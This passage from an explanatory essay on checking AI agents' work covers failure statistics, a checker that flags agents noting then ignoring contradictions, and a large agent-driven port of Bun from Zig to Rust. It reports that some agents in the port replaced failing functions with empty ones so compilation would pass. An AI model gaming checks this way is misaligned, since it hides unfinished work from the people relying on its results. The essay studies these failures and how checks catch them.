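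Using this classification, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 23.5% of failures to verification. In 9.1%, an agent checked the result and wrongly approved it. In 8.2%, the check was missing or incomplete, and in 6.2%, the agent stopped too early. Telling agents to check their work would therefore address only part of the problem, since wrong approvals were slightly more common than missing or incomplete checks. The percentages also do not show how many tasks a better check would rescue, because each of these runs already contained another fault that the agent would still have had to repair.

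Sometimes an agent states a conflict and then acts without resolving it. In one task, an agent had to reconstruct a network of arrows between variables, and the instructions ruled out any arrow pointing to a variable called U. Its software produced two such arrows. The agent wrote that this contradicted the instructions, then reversed both arrows without examining why the software had produced them. The run failed. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) uses its title term for this pattern. The pattern is an inconsistency within one run, which error-incoherence does not measure.

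Claude Sonnet 4.6 read complete records of runs on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, to flag any run that showed the pattern. The main test used an agent built on Qwen3.5-35B, and a replication used Gemma 4 31B. The first two rows below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs flagged | 15 of 28 (54%) | 9 of 26 (35%) |
| Successful runs flagged | 1 of 16 (6%) | 3 of 17 (18%) |
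| Failure rate of flagged runs | 94% | 75% |
| Failure rate of other runs | 46% | 55% |
| p-value for the difference | 0.003 | 0.31 |

The Gemma result is in the same direction but not statistically significant. Pandya and colleagues note that 13 of the Gemma runs contained no written reasoning for the checker to read. Among the third of Gemma runs with the most reasoning, the failure rate was 30 percentage points higher for flagged runs than for unflagged ones. But flagged runs failed less often in the middle third, and each third has only about 14 runs, so these subgroup results are inconclusive.

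Counting words such as "but", "however" and "wait" identified failed runs almost as well as the checker did. Each method flagged 16 Qwen runs; 15 of the checker's had failed, as had 14 of the word counter's. No human confirmed that the flagged passages show the pattern, and the checker may be detecting something simpler, such as long stretches of doubt on hard tasks. It does quote the passages it flags, so a person can examine them.

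The first flag typically came after more than 80% of the run was over. A flag that late saves little work, but it can still help someone decide whether to accept the result.

### Tests that a computer can run

In another Terminal-Bench run, the agent declared success, but two tests then failed because a name in its program did not match the required one. The agent had never checked the name, so a reader looking for conflicts in its reasoning would have found none. A test that runs the program exposes this kind of error even when the agent believes the program is correct.

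The largest recent example of agents checking their work against such tests is the translation of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, describes the project. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at public prices.

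Sumner first worked with Claude on two reference files, one matching patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust and the other recording how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. For each file to be translated, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner tried this procedure on three files before starting on the rest. Up to 64 agents worked at a time, first translating the files, then working through the errors reported by the compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program), and finally working through the failing tests.

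The reviewing agents ran in separate contexts and received only the changed lines, with the instruction to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the code passed memory to a library that would need it later, then freed it immediately. The compiler accepted this, but a reviewer noticed that the library would use the memory after it had been freed.

The code still had to be run after it was reviewed. Two agents had read every line by the end of the first pass, but Sumner reports that none of it worked yet. Once the agents had resolved the dependencies between the parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Many of these probably came from translating the files separately, since he had told the agents not to run the compiler during that pass.

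Bun's tests were unusually independent of the new code. They existed before the translation and are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could be run on both versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests and made 1.39 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new version when all the tests passed on six platforms, after confirming that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

Agents can also pass a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked for every part to compile, some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. The compiler accepted these, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The tests run later could catch an empty function if they called it.

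Even so, 19 known faults that were not in the old version got past the compiler, the reviewers and the tests. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one statement both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig runs the whole statement in every build, but Rust's equivalent is removed from the version that users receive, so the file was never added in that version. A reviewer comparing the two texts could easily have mistaken such a line for a faithful translation. Another fault was a placeholder value that lowered a limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

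Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Anthropic was distributing the new version by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed copy of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. This shows that people were using the port, but not how many faults it still had.

The port shows that agents can complete a very large job when the work divides into files, an older program defines the right behaviour, and extensive tests already exist. It cannot show which of these mattered, because nobody repeated the job without the reviewers, with a single long-running agent, or with fewer tests. Sumner does not say how many errors each check caught or how many false alarms the reviewers raised. He also watched the process and changed the instructions when it went wrong. The 19 faults are only those known by July 2026, before the final release, so they do not give an error rate. A new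 product would have lacked the most independent of these checks, comparison with an older version.

### When a check reduces bias

A check can make the right answer more likely even when a majority vote would usually pick the wrong one. Model 2, the earlier example with four answer options, gives the right answer, A, in 40% of its runs and the wrong answer B in the other 60%. Suppose software keeps asking it until a checker accepts the answer, and the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each run then has a 38% chance of producing an accepted A and a 12% chance of producing an accepted B, so 76% of accepted answers are A.

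| Method | Right answers | Bias squared | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 40% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| Vote of many runs | Nearly 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Retrying until an independent checker accepts | 76% | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Retrying with a checker that accepts A and B equally often | 40% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 |

The independent check removes most of the bias because it rejects B however often the model repeats it. Error-incoherence rises from 0.40 to 0.76 even though the total error falls by more than half. If the checker accepts A and B equally often, retrying does not improve accuracy. If it mistakes B for the right answer, retrying lowers accuracy. For example, if the model gives A 40% of the time and B 60%, and the checker accepts 20% of the A answers and 95% of the B answers, A makes up 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.57), or about 12%, of accepted answers.

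When a model usually gets a question right, a check mainly removes occasional mistakes, which voting could often remove too. Checks are therefore most valuable where voting fails, on hard steps and on work such as software repair.

Retrying helps only if the model sometimes gives a right answer. If all its answers are wrong, the best a check can do is reject them all, which leaves the task undone but may prevent a wrong payment. With an imperfect checker, the share of accepted results that are wrong grows as the task gets harder. If a model succeeds in only 1% of attempts and the same checker judges them, 95% of the accepted results will be wrong, so software that retries until a result passes will usually return a wrong one.

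### Work that is as hard to check as to do

Some results are much easier to check than to produce. A program can instantly confirm that a board in Checkers Jumping has the right number of checkers, and a proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof that took months to find. But someone still has to make sure the check tests for the right thing. A valid proof can prove a statement that does not express what its author meant, and some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct fixes.

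Other results take as much work to check as to produce. To check a running total, for example, a model has to look up the numbers and add them again. Comparing the two attempts is like taking a vote between them, so it misses any error they share. A program that does the addition would be a better check, but it would also make the model unnecessary for that step.

Omissions are hard to check for a different reason. Nothing in the text marks where something is missing, so the reviewer has to work out what should be there, which is much of the original task. In Song's experiment, a fresh review by Claude caught 48% of factual errors but only 19% of missing functions. GPT-5.4, which also received the original request, caught 58% and 21%. When Claude was given the request too, in a fresh conversation, it caught only 13% of the missing functions, though the request might be expected to help a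 reviewer notice gaps.
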